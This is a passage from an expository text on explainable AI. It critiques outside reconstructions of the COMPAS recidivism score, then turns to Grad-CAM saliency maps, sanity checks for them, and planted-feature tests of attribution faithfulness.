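Subtracting this line from a person's raw score leaves the part that age does not explain. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old both have a raw general score of −0.5. The age term is −1.30 for the younger person and −2.79 for the older one, leaving 0.80 and 2.29. The rest of the questionnaire must have added almost three times as much to the older person's score.

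This is better than regressing the score on the available features. In a regression, the estimated effect of age can include the effect of missing survey answers that vary with age. Using the lower edge avoids this if the assumptions hold, because the missing answers add nothing to the scores of the people on it.

The bent line also shows a problem with ProPublica's three age groups. ProPublica's regression treats everyone under 25 as the same age, but according to the reconstruction, an 18-year-old gets 0.92 more points on the violence score than a 24-year-old. Race is correlated with age in the Broward data. If the black defendants in an age group were younger on average than the white ones, some of the effect of age would appear in the regression as an effect of race.

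ProPublica's coefficient for race may therefore reflect both an error from measuring age too coarsely and a real gap in scores between black and white defendants of the same age and record. That gap would come from other questionnaire items. The objection about age groups applies only to the error.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) also made a mistake about ProPublica's treatment of age. In the abstract of a draft of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, they wrote that ProPublica had assumed age has a linear effect. The final version correctly describes ProPublica's three age groups. Anyone could check this because ProPublica had published its data and code.

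### How much difference race makes

After subtracting the age component from the score, the researchers tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. They used a linear model and three kinds of more flexible model. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical gap between the predicted and actual remainder, in raw-score points.

| Model | General, without race | General, with race | Violence, without race | Violence, with race |
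|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Including race reduced the error by only about 2% or 3%. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known. They also found a large coefficient for race when they repeated ProPublica's regression, so they disagreed only with how ProPublica interpreted the result.

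Their argument against ProPublica is sound: an accurate imitation of COMPAS that uses race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race. But "at most weak" is too strong a conclusion from these errors. In a linear model with a single yes-or-no column for race, the drop in squared error equals $b^2v$. Here $b$ is the gap in score between the two groups, and $v$ is the variance in race that the other features leave unexplained. This variance cannot exceed 0.25, so for the general score

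$$b^2\ge\frac{0.573^2-0.562^2}{0.25}\approx 0.05,\qquad b\ge 0.22$$

That is about how much a young defendant's score would rise if he were four years younger. The calculation is rough, but it shows why a small change in prediction error can hide a gap that matters to defendants. The models predict the remainder so badly that closing a gap of 0.22 barely improves their predictions.

The researchers also judged a similar change by a different standard. Putting age back among the features hardly reduced the error, and they took this to mean that the bent line had captured everything about age. For boosted trees and the general score, adding age reduced the error from 0.513 to 0.507, while adding race reduced it by more than twice as much.

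None of this shows that the gap comes from a proxy for race. If the researchers measured criminal history badly, their measure would miss some of its effect on the score, and race would help to predict the part they missed.

### Testing the reconstruction

The reconstruction is itself a post-hoc explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS can verify it. The subscales for the general score use 26 questionnaire items, and the researchers had four of them. The missing 22 were all the items on work, education and drug use. For the violence score, they had 11 of 26 items, none of them on work or education.

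These gaps affect even the lower edge. Suppose that hardly any 18-year-olds get the lowest possible value for work and education, because few have finished their training or found a steady job. Then no 18-year-old's score shows the age term alone, and the edge will be too high among the young. A formula with a linear age term could then produce a bent edge. The bend in the violence score is sharpest at around 22, when many people are entering work. The researchers checked their assumption as far as they could for the criminal history subscales, but had no data to check it for work and education.

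Subtracting the edge from a person's score may also fail to remove the full effect of age at first arrest. Everyone on the edge was first arrested at their current age, so the edge shows the sum of the two age terms. For a 40-year-old first arrested at 18, the subtraction removes only the age points of someone first arrested at 40, and any extra points for the early arrest stay in the remainder.

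Surprisingly, after subtracting the effect of age, the researchers also found only a weak connection between either score and a defendant's past crimes. They list people with long records and very low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but got the lowest possible violence score. A clerk may have entered the wrong record, the software may have miscalculated, or the formula may give little weight to past crimes. We can't determine which from the published scores.

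Northpointe replied in 2020, and Rudin, Wang and Coker answered in a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company called the equation in its guide a "clearly informal description" and wrote that the guide was not the place to discuss "appropriate variable transformations". Rudin and colleagues took this to mean that the formula may well transform age, as they had guessed. Northpointe's reply is the best evidence that the score depends nonlinearly on age, since it comes from people who know the formula, but it doesn't confirm the shape of the curve. Rudin and colleagues also reasonably asked how a practitioner was supposed to know that an equation was informal.

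Northpointe had better objections to the rest of the work. The researchers compared models with and without age, but both versions included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age, so the comparison was a poor test of whether any effect of age remained. They replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they redid part of the analysis with arrests, they found a clearer lower edge for criminal history. They thought cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. This undermines their earlier finding that criminal history matters little and makes the small gains from adding race harder to interpret.

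The violence score uses at most 26 of the questionnaire's 137 items, as the researchers' own list of subscales had shown. This weakens Rudin's point about typing errors, because at the same 1% error rate, about 23% of violence scores would be based on at least one wrong entry, not 73%.

### Many models that fit almost equally well

For each model of COMPAS that used race, Rudin's team found one without race that was almost as accurate. Statisticians call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. In 2019, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed examining the whole set instead of picking one model from it.

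They measure how much a model $g$ relies on a feature by shuffling that feature among the people in the data, which breaks its connection with everything else, and comparing the errors:

$$\text{reliance}(g)=\frac{\text{error of } g \text{ after shuffling}}{\text{error of } g \text{ before shuffling}}$$

A reliance of 1 means that the model does no worse without the feature. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all linear ones, and a tolerance for error. The lowest and highest reliance among the models within that tolerance form a range, which Fisher and colleagues call model class reliance.

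Suppose that half of a town's defendants are black and that a secret score labels half of all defendants high-risk. A rule based on prior arrests matches 90% of the labels, and a rule based on race matches 88%. An analyst who tolerates errors of up to 12% has to keep both. A rule's reliance on race is its error after race is shuffled among defendants, divided by its original error. Shuffling doesn't change the error of the rule based on prior arrests, so its reliance is 1. The rule based on race becomes a guess, and its error rises from 12% to 50%, so its reliance is about 4.2. The range for race therefore runs from 1, or slightly below, to at least 4.2. An analyst who reported only one of the rules would give a confident and possibly wrong account of the secret score.

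A narrower range of reliance on race would be more informative. If every good imitation of COMPAS relied heavily on race, nothing else in the data could replace the information race carried. If COMPAS belongs to the class of models under study, its own reliance must fall within the range, because it imitates itself perfectly. In that case, if no good imitation relied heavily on race, COMPAS would not either.

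When Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, they found that some good imitations relied on race and others hardly did, so the data are compatible with either. COMPAS also uses survey answers that are missing from the data, so it is not one of the models that can be built from the available features. Even if all the good imitations had relied on race to a similar degree, that would not have settled how COMPAS works.

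The missing questionnaire answers are a bigger obstacle than the secret weights. COMPAS has no random element, so two people with the same inputs should get the same raw score. If Northpointe's equation were exact, an analyst who knew the two ages and three subscale values of six suitably varied defendants could solve for all five weights and a constant. The analyst would need more people if the equation transforms age, but Broward County assessed thousands. With the full questionnaires, researchers could also measure directly how answers about work or drug use differ between black and white defendants, and by how many points those differences change the score.

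Without the answers, outsiders have measured error rates and rearrest rates by race. They have also shown that, if their assumptions hold, the published equation does not fit the scores. But they have not been able to tell whether the questions about work, education and drug use raise black defendants' scores, which is the part of the dispute about proxies for race.

### Disclosure under seal

In its reply, Northpointe wrote that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues answered that defendants do not have this access. In Wisconsin, a presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn that the company has invoked its proprietary rights to prevent disclosure of how the formula weighs factors. Rudin and colleagues also reported that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they welcomed.

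A lawsuit in New York then forced a more limited disclosure. Carlos Flores and other people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as children sued the state's parole board. They argued that COMPAS might count their youth against them and that the board relied on it without knowing how it treated age. In February 2021, a federal court ordered Northpointe to hand over the regression models for the general and violence scores, along with the data behind them. Only certain lawyers and approved experts could see them.

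Rudin was the plaintiffs' expert in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021). Northpointe objected that giving her access "would threaten [its] very existence", but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York disagreed. It reasoned that the lawyers could not understand the technical material without her, that she had no ties to a competitor, and that she had sworn to keep the material confidential.

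The case has not produced a public answer. Clearinghouse, a database of American lawsuits, records that the judge in *Flores v. Stanford* ordered settlement talks in February 2023 and that the parties were in mediation that May. It still lists the case as ongoing. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) find that disputes about AI often end in settlement or dismissal because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models.

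The court's order allowed Rudin to compare her bent line with the real formula but barred her from telling anyone outside the case whether they matched.

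## What saliency maps of images leave out

Developers who want to explain an image classifier usually have the complete model and all of its inputs, which outsiders lacked with COMPAS. But even a small photograph contains about 50,000 pixels, and nobody could read a list of that many attributions. A saliency map, or heat map, shows the attributions as colours, with the warmest colours marking the highest values.

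### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM explains convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image and then slide more filters across the results, layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern is present at each position. Early layers detect simple patterns, such as edges, while late layers can detect parts of objects. The rest of the network turns the last feature maps into a score for each class.

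Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose to explain the last convolutional layer because its patterns mean the most and its grid still records where they are. To make a map for a class such as "tiger cat", the software does the following:

1. It runs the image through the network and keeps the last feature maps, $A^1, A^2$ and so on.
2. It computes the gradient of the class's score $y^c$ with respect to every number in those maps.
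3. It averages the gradients over the $Z$ positions of each feature map, which gives that feature map a single weight.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results, and replaces any negative total with zero.
5. It stretches the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and colours it.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\qquad\qquad L^c=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

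Suppose a network has only three feature maps, each a two-by-two grid, and scores a class by adding up their weighted values. Its input is a photograph of a husky behind a fence, with a lake in the distance.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Weight for "husky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Long straight edges | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
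| Weighted sum | 4 | −3 | 2 | 0 | |
| Grad-CAM map | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |

The score for "husky" is 4 − 3 + 2 = 3, and the heat map marks the left side of the picture, where the dog is. Real grids are finer but still coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used network, the grid is 14 by 14, so 196 numbers cover the whole photograph.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM's maps locate objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They drew a box around the largest region where a map exceeded 15% of its maximum. The label or the box was wrong for 56.5% of the images, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from plain gradients. The classifier, VGG-16, mislabelled 30.4% of the images, so Grad-CAM found the object in about 62% of the images that VGG-16 labelled correctly.

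### A husky and a flute

Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a Siberian husky. One is for the network's "Siberian husky" score and the other is for its "transverse flute" score, yet they look essentially the same. Neither map shows how the same part of the picture could be evidence for both a dog and a musical instrument.

The invented network can produce the same result. Suppose its weights for "flute" are 0 for fur, 0.1 for long straight edges and −0.1 for water. The Grad-CAM map for "flute" is then 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0. Software usually rescales each map so that its highest value gets the warmest colour, which makes the maps for "husky" and "flute" look identical. Yet the network used fur for "husky" and the fence for "flute", and its score for "husky" is ten times its score for "flute".

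Rudin objects that researchers often demonstrate a saliency method with only the map for the correct class. Someone who sees a husky's face highlighted in the map for "husky" will probably conclude that the network recognises huskies by their faces. Seeing the same map for "flute" would correct that impression. Rudin adds that the maps could be identical for every class even if the network were always wrong, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges. Researchers could easily avoid this problem by printing the maps for a few wrong classes next to the map for the correct one.

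Rudin's example is a single photograph, and how often the maps for different classes coincide depends on the method. Selvaraju and colleagues used a photograph of a cat and a dog to compare Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for both animals, while Grad-CAM marked the cat for the cat class and the dog for the dog class. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes a method that compares the gradients of all the classes' scores, not just the chosen one, and blanks out features that the comparison shows to be irrelevant.

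These methods can separate a cat from a dog, but they don't show which features of the cat matter. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse Grad-CAM map doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. To add detail, they multiply the map by the output of guided backpropagation. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes, ears and eyes.

Even a more detailed saliency map cannot separate properties that occupy the same place. If a map highlights a fire engine, the network may be using its red colour, its outline or its shiny surface. The map also doesn't show how the network combines the patterns it detects. Suppose one network multiplies the strengths of two patterns and another adds them. When both strengths are 1, gradient times input gives each pattern a value of 1 in either network. But covering one pattern reduces the first network's output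 from 1 to 0 and the second's from 2 to 1.

Step 4 removes evidence against a class. The lake lowers the score for "husky" from 6 to 3, but the map leaves it blank, as if it had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other objects, and they found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating the right object. That justifies dropping them when the goal is to find the dog, but not when it is to explain the score. Rudin grants that a saliency map can at least show which parts of an image a classifier does not use, but Grad-CAM is unsafe even for this, because a blank area may have lowered the score.

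Editing the photograph and running the network again would answer some of these questions. Painting the fire engine blue would show whether the colour matters, and painting over the lake would show how the lake affects the husky's score.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM maps depends little on what a network has learned. They reasoned that a map explaining a trained network should change when the network loses what it learned.

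"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. In the first, the researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers in steps, starting at the output and working towards the image, and compared the new map with the original after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised the labels with more than 95% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new images.

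The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. When the labels were random, the map from guided backpropagation did change, but it still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, which looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the labels were random.

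In maps made with integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of the network. But the positive and negative values were rearranged so much that the maps' rank correlation with the originals fell to zero almost at once.

The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their attribution is also zero, and the digit shows up even when the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network with a single layer of filters and showed why gradients trace edges. Neighbouring pixels in a uniform area switch the same units on and off and so get the same gradient, while pixels along an edge get a different one. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar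 to some of the saliency maps.

The experiment is strong evidence against judging maps by eye. A network with random weights can produce a map that follows the outline of a bird, so such a map doesn't show that the network recognises birds.

### Problems with the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suggested that the test images might have caused some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it. A network with random weights may also respond to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps would then match even if the method was faithful to both networks.

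They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training, the network labeled about 77% of images correctly. Maps from both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation concentrated on the espresso, while their maps for a network with random weights marked both halves. So guided backpropagation does respond to training, at least on some tasks.

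Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by looking at examples, but they knew the right answer. The original failure still matters despite their result. If a trained network and a random one produce the same map for an ordinary photograph, users can't learn from the map what training added, regardless of whether the method or the photograph is at fault.

The way researchers score the test causes another problem. A common measure of similarity between two maps, $A$ and $B$, contains the factor

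$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, and so get an almost perfect score for being different. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them to pass.

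Binder and colleagues also show that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after. Strong signals from below tend to stay strong as well. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another group of the same size, and raises the input to the next layer. With random weights, the chance that the weaker group raises it by more is only

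$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan 5\approx 0.06$$

Some networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. In ResNet-34, one such network, scrambling a layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores.

These arguments favour layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Binder and several co-authors had developed and which tends to score poorly in the test. (One of Adebayo's co-authors had helped to develop SmoothGrad.) But readers can check the mathematics for themselves. Binder and colleagues agree that explanations should change when a network's weights do. They object only to ranking methods by how much their maps change, since some maps change more than they should.

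Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. In one version they averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, which removed much of the noise and made gradient methods score worse. In the other they scrambled the whole network at once and measured how much more complex the map became:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$$

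Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the scrambled network, and $p_b$ is the share of the map's values in histogram bin $b$. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods in this version, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

A weakness of the complexity score is that it uses a histogram, which ignores where the values are in the heat map. If randomizing the network's weights moved all of a map's colour from the dog to the sky, $q$ would be zero, the same as if nothing had changed.

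Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, and the maps from all ten changed to some degree when they scrambled the network. All ten therefore pass if the test only requires the map to change. None did well in absolute terms, and in some settings a map of random numbers ranked slightly above Grad-CAM. The researchers also measured the reliability of the original test and its two repaired versions on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, and the repaired versions usually scored higher.

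The results may not carry over to other kinds of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the checks on text and found that the conclusions for images did not directly transfer (*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*).

Researchers still use the 2018 procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image network, found little rank correlation between the maps before and after scrambling the network's weights, and inferred that the model uses the highlighted regions. That inference goes too far, because the low correlation only rules out a map that ignores the weights. Unfaithful maps and noise can also depend on the weights.

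### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

Doctors want to know whether the map marks the disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines. The X-rays covered ten common conditions, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs.

One of their measures was overlap, the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area covered by either. If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels and the map marks 300, including 80 of the radiologist's, the overlap is 80/320, or 25%. The other measure was whether the map's highest-scoring point fell inside the outline, which can happen even when the map also marks a large area outside the disease.

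Radiologists don't draw identical outlines, so the researchers asked a separate group to outline the same images and scored their outlines in the same way. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from such a coarse grid. Harvard Medical School titled its news report on the study *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

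A poor match may occur because the map incorrectly shows what the network used, or because the network used something other than the disease. The second happened with the networks that relied on left and right markers in chest X-rays. The maps that revealed this highlighted the markers, so they would have scored close to zero on overlap even though they correctly showed what the networks used.

In a later statement for the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin wrote that explanations are often unfaithful to the black box, "particularly in medical imaging". The X-ray benchmark alone cannot establish that, but it does show that doctors should not treat these heat maps as a guide to where the disease is, though many probably would.

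*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) found similarly poor results when it applied Grad-CAM to a network that reads three-dimensional scans. A radiologist examined 150 of the maps without knowing which method had produced each one. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice of the scan, and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion. The study was promoting a rival method, but bias in the comparison is unlikely to explain a score of zero out of 150.

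*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review, still describes saliency maps, and Grad-CAM in particular, as the dominant approach in its field. It cites a benchmark in which Grad-CAM scored 0.41 for placing its hottest point on the lesion. Of the 14 studies in the review, five judged explanations only by how plausible they looked, seven measured the quality of explanations on their own data, and two used outside data. None tested whether the explanations affected the people who read the images.

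Agreement with a doctor's outline measures plausibility, which can conflict with faithfulness. *Saliency-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark for visual explanations, calls for methods that highlight the regions that influence a model's predictions, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". When the model relies on a marker in the corner of an X-ray, no map can both show what influenced the prediction and match human reasoning.

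Even specialists find it hard to discount a saliency map that looks plausible. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) scored maps of chest X-rays by keeping only the highest-ranked regions and recording the network's output as the share of the image kept increased. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random mask's 0.683. The paper advised caution about the metric, partly because Grad-CAM's heat maps had looked more focused than those of methods that scored higher. How focused a map looks is poor evidence against the metric, as Adebayo and colleagues had shown six years earlier, though the metric may well be at fault.

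### Naming what is in the region

The main answer to Rudin's complaint is to report what the network found in a region as well as where the region is. Researchers call these findings concepts. In the invented network, they could draw a separate map for each pattern, and the explanations for "husky" and "flute" would no longer look alike. The explanation for "husky" would show fur on the left and water, with a negative sign, at the top right. The explanation for "flute" would show long straight edges and water.

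*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) does this by extending LRP. LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, with each unit dividing its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. The extension keeps only the part that flows through chosen units. With a common form of the rule, unit $i$ receives

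$$R_i=\sum_j \delta_j\,\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the share of unit $j$ in the layer above, $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to it, and $\delta_j$ is 1 for the chosen units and 0 for the others. If an analyst chooses the filter that responds to fur, the result is a map of where fur affected the score.

For simplicity, the method can treat each filter as representing a single concept. But if a filter responds to both fur and dry grass, a map for that filter has the same ambiguity as the original heat map. The method also relies on LRP's assumptions about how to divide the score.

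Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for concepts in combinations of units instead. Their main example is a photograph of a man on the Moon, which the network ResNet50 labelled "shovel". An ordinary heat map shows only which parts of the picture mattered. CRAFT attributes the decision mainly to two concepts and marks where each one occurs. The concepts are "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway. Fel and colleagues suggest that the training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers.

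This is a much better explanation than a heat map because it makes a strange mistake understandable and gives an engineer something to fix, such as the lack of spacesuits in the training data.

CRAFT splits the network into a lower part, which turns an image into activations, and an upper part, which turns the activations into an output. It collects the activations for many image patches in a table $A$ and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

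$$A\approx UW,\qquad U\ge 0,\; W\ge 0$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, described by how active it makes each unit, and $U$ records how much of each concept a patch contains. CRAFT then estimates how much each concept matters to the output and draws a map for each one. It can also split a broad concept into narrower ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that the method assumes activations are never negative. That holds for networks whose units replace negative values with zero, but many newer image networks don't do this.

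The tables contain only numbers, so people have to name each concept by looking at the patches that contain the most of it. One analyst might call a concept "ski pants" and another might call it "thick pale cloth", and the two names suggest different repairs. The engineer could test the names by showing the network a skier in dark trousers.

The choice of concepts is not always unique either. Suppose that three patches produce activations of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1) in two units. If an analyst uses the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first patch contains two parts of one and one part of the other. If the analyst uses (2, 1) and (1, 2) instead, the first patch is a pure example of one concept, and the third contains a third of each. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but the analyst would look at different patches when naming the concepts.

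Concept maps also leave out how the network combines the concepts it detects. The network might have labelled the astronaut a "shovel" because of the dirt alone, the trousers alone or only the two together. Fel and colleagues rank the concepts by importance, but a ranking doesn't distinguish between these cases. Telling them apart would require editing the photograph to remove the dirt, then the trousers, then both, and running the network each time. Rudin would rather build networks that calculate their scores by comparing parts of an image with stored examples, so that nobody has to reconstruct the concepts afterwards.

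## Tests of faithfulness and why they conflict

Scrambling a network's weights can reveal that a saliency map depends little on training, but it can't show that a map is correct. To check that, researchers need to know what the model uses. They can plant a feature in the training data that any model must use to do well.

### Planting a feature

A planted feature is a fair test of an explanation only if the network relies on that feature. Suppose every x-ray from a cancer centre has a watermark. A network trained on these images might rely on the watermark, but it might learn to recognise tumours instead, and then a map that highlighted only tumours would be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, find this flaw in earlier tests, including the benchmark in Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature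 Importance*, whose results suggested that some methods tend to credit unimportant features. In another test, researchers matched dogs and birds to fixed backgrounds and assumed that the network used only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could do well from the animal alone.

Their solution is to spoil the original labels first. Each label stays the same with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, so a model that uses only the original features can expect to be right at most $\max(r, 1-r)$ of the time. With $r=0.5$, it can do no better than a coin toss. The researchers then add the watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A network that gets 95% of new images right must be using the watermark, and a good map should put nearly all of its attribution there. They measure the share as

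$$\text{Attr\%}=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $F$ is the region where the planted feature can appear. The region counts even in images without a watermark, because its absence tells the network that the label is negative.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, using images altered with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. They tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70% of runs that passed 95% accuracy. No method consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map.

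Some attribution outside the region may be correct, since irrelevant pixels can shift a network's score without changing its answer. This is a less convincing explanation for results near chance. In a similar test on beer reviews with random labels, the researchers changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifiers were over 97% accurate, so they must have relied on these words. The words made up 7.9% of the text but received only 10.3% of the attention weights on average.

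Watermarks were often easier to detect when present than when missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found the same asymmetry inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They trained classifiers to read a sentence's sentiment from these features, then either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. Ranking all the features that changed above the others would score 1, and ranking features at random would score about 0.5. The attributions scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions.

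The baseline may explain the difference. A feature that is active in only a few sentences has an average near zero, so switching it off leaves its value close to the baseline, and the feature gets almost no credit. Using the original sentence as the baseline would have made the deleted word stand out, but Xie and Al-Moubayed rejected this because it would have built the answer into the test.

### Signals that the user does not suspect

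In these tests, the researchers know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, consider an engineer who does not. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of one class, such as hand x-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10%. They then compared the networks' saliency maps, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for gradient maps:

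| Comparison | Hand x-rays | Knee x-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag: its map of a tagged image against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network: its map of a tagged image against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Maps of an untagged image from the two networks | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

For dog breeds, the map resembled the tag more closely when the network did not rely on the tag than when it did. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in the map would therefore have poor evidence that the network relied on it.

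Adebayo and colleagues take the last row to mean that maps of untagged images give no warning. The numbers don't support this very well, because a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak on the paper's own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. But an engineer usually has no sound version of the network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag. When the planted signal was a blurred background, the methods performed poorly even if the tester knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals.

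The researchers also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. Without a warning about spurious signals, people gave the faulty classifier a median of 3 when shown any of three kinds of explanation and 4 when shown no explanation. After a warning, only people using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it suits someone who already suspects a particular concept is influencing the output.

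### Explanations of coin tosses

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random strings of 20 symbols with random labels. There was no signal to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance. They then recorded which symbol each of six attribution methods ranked first. Over many strings, a method without positional bias should rank each of the 20 positions first about 5% of the time.

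The plain gradient strongly favoured certain positions, often the start of the string. On a scale where 0 means no preference, it scored 0.66 for ModernBERT on strings of full stops and commas, while LIME scored 0.07. When every symbol in a string was different, the gradient's preference for position in ModernBERT fell to 0.05, but its preference for certain symbols was 0.56.

Kamp and colleagues attribute at least part of the bias to the methods, because different methods gave different results for the same classifier. This evidence is not conclusive, because even a classifier trained on coin tosses may really be more sensitive to the first symbol, in which case the gradient is right. Methods can also differ because they measure different things. A safer conclusion is that a word can rank highest in a text because of its position, so its rank alone does not show that its meaning mattered.

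### Language models' stated reasons

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a text that works through a question before the answer. The model writes this text, so it isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation, but people read it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

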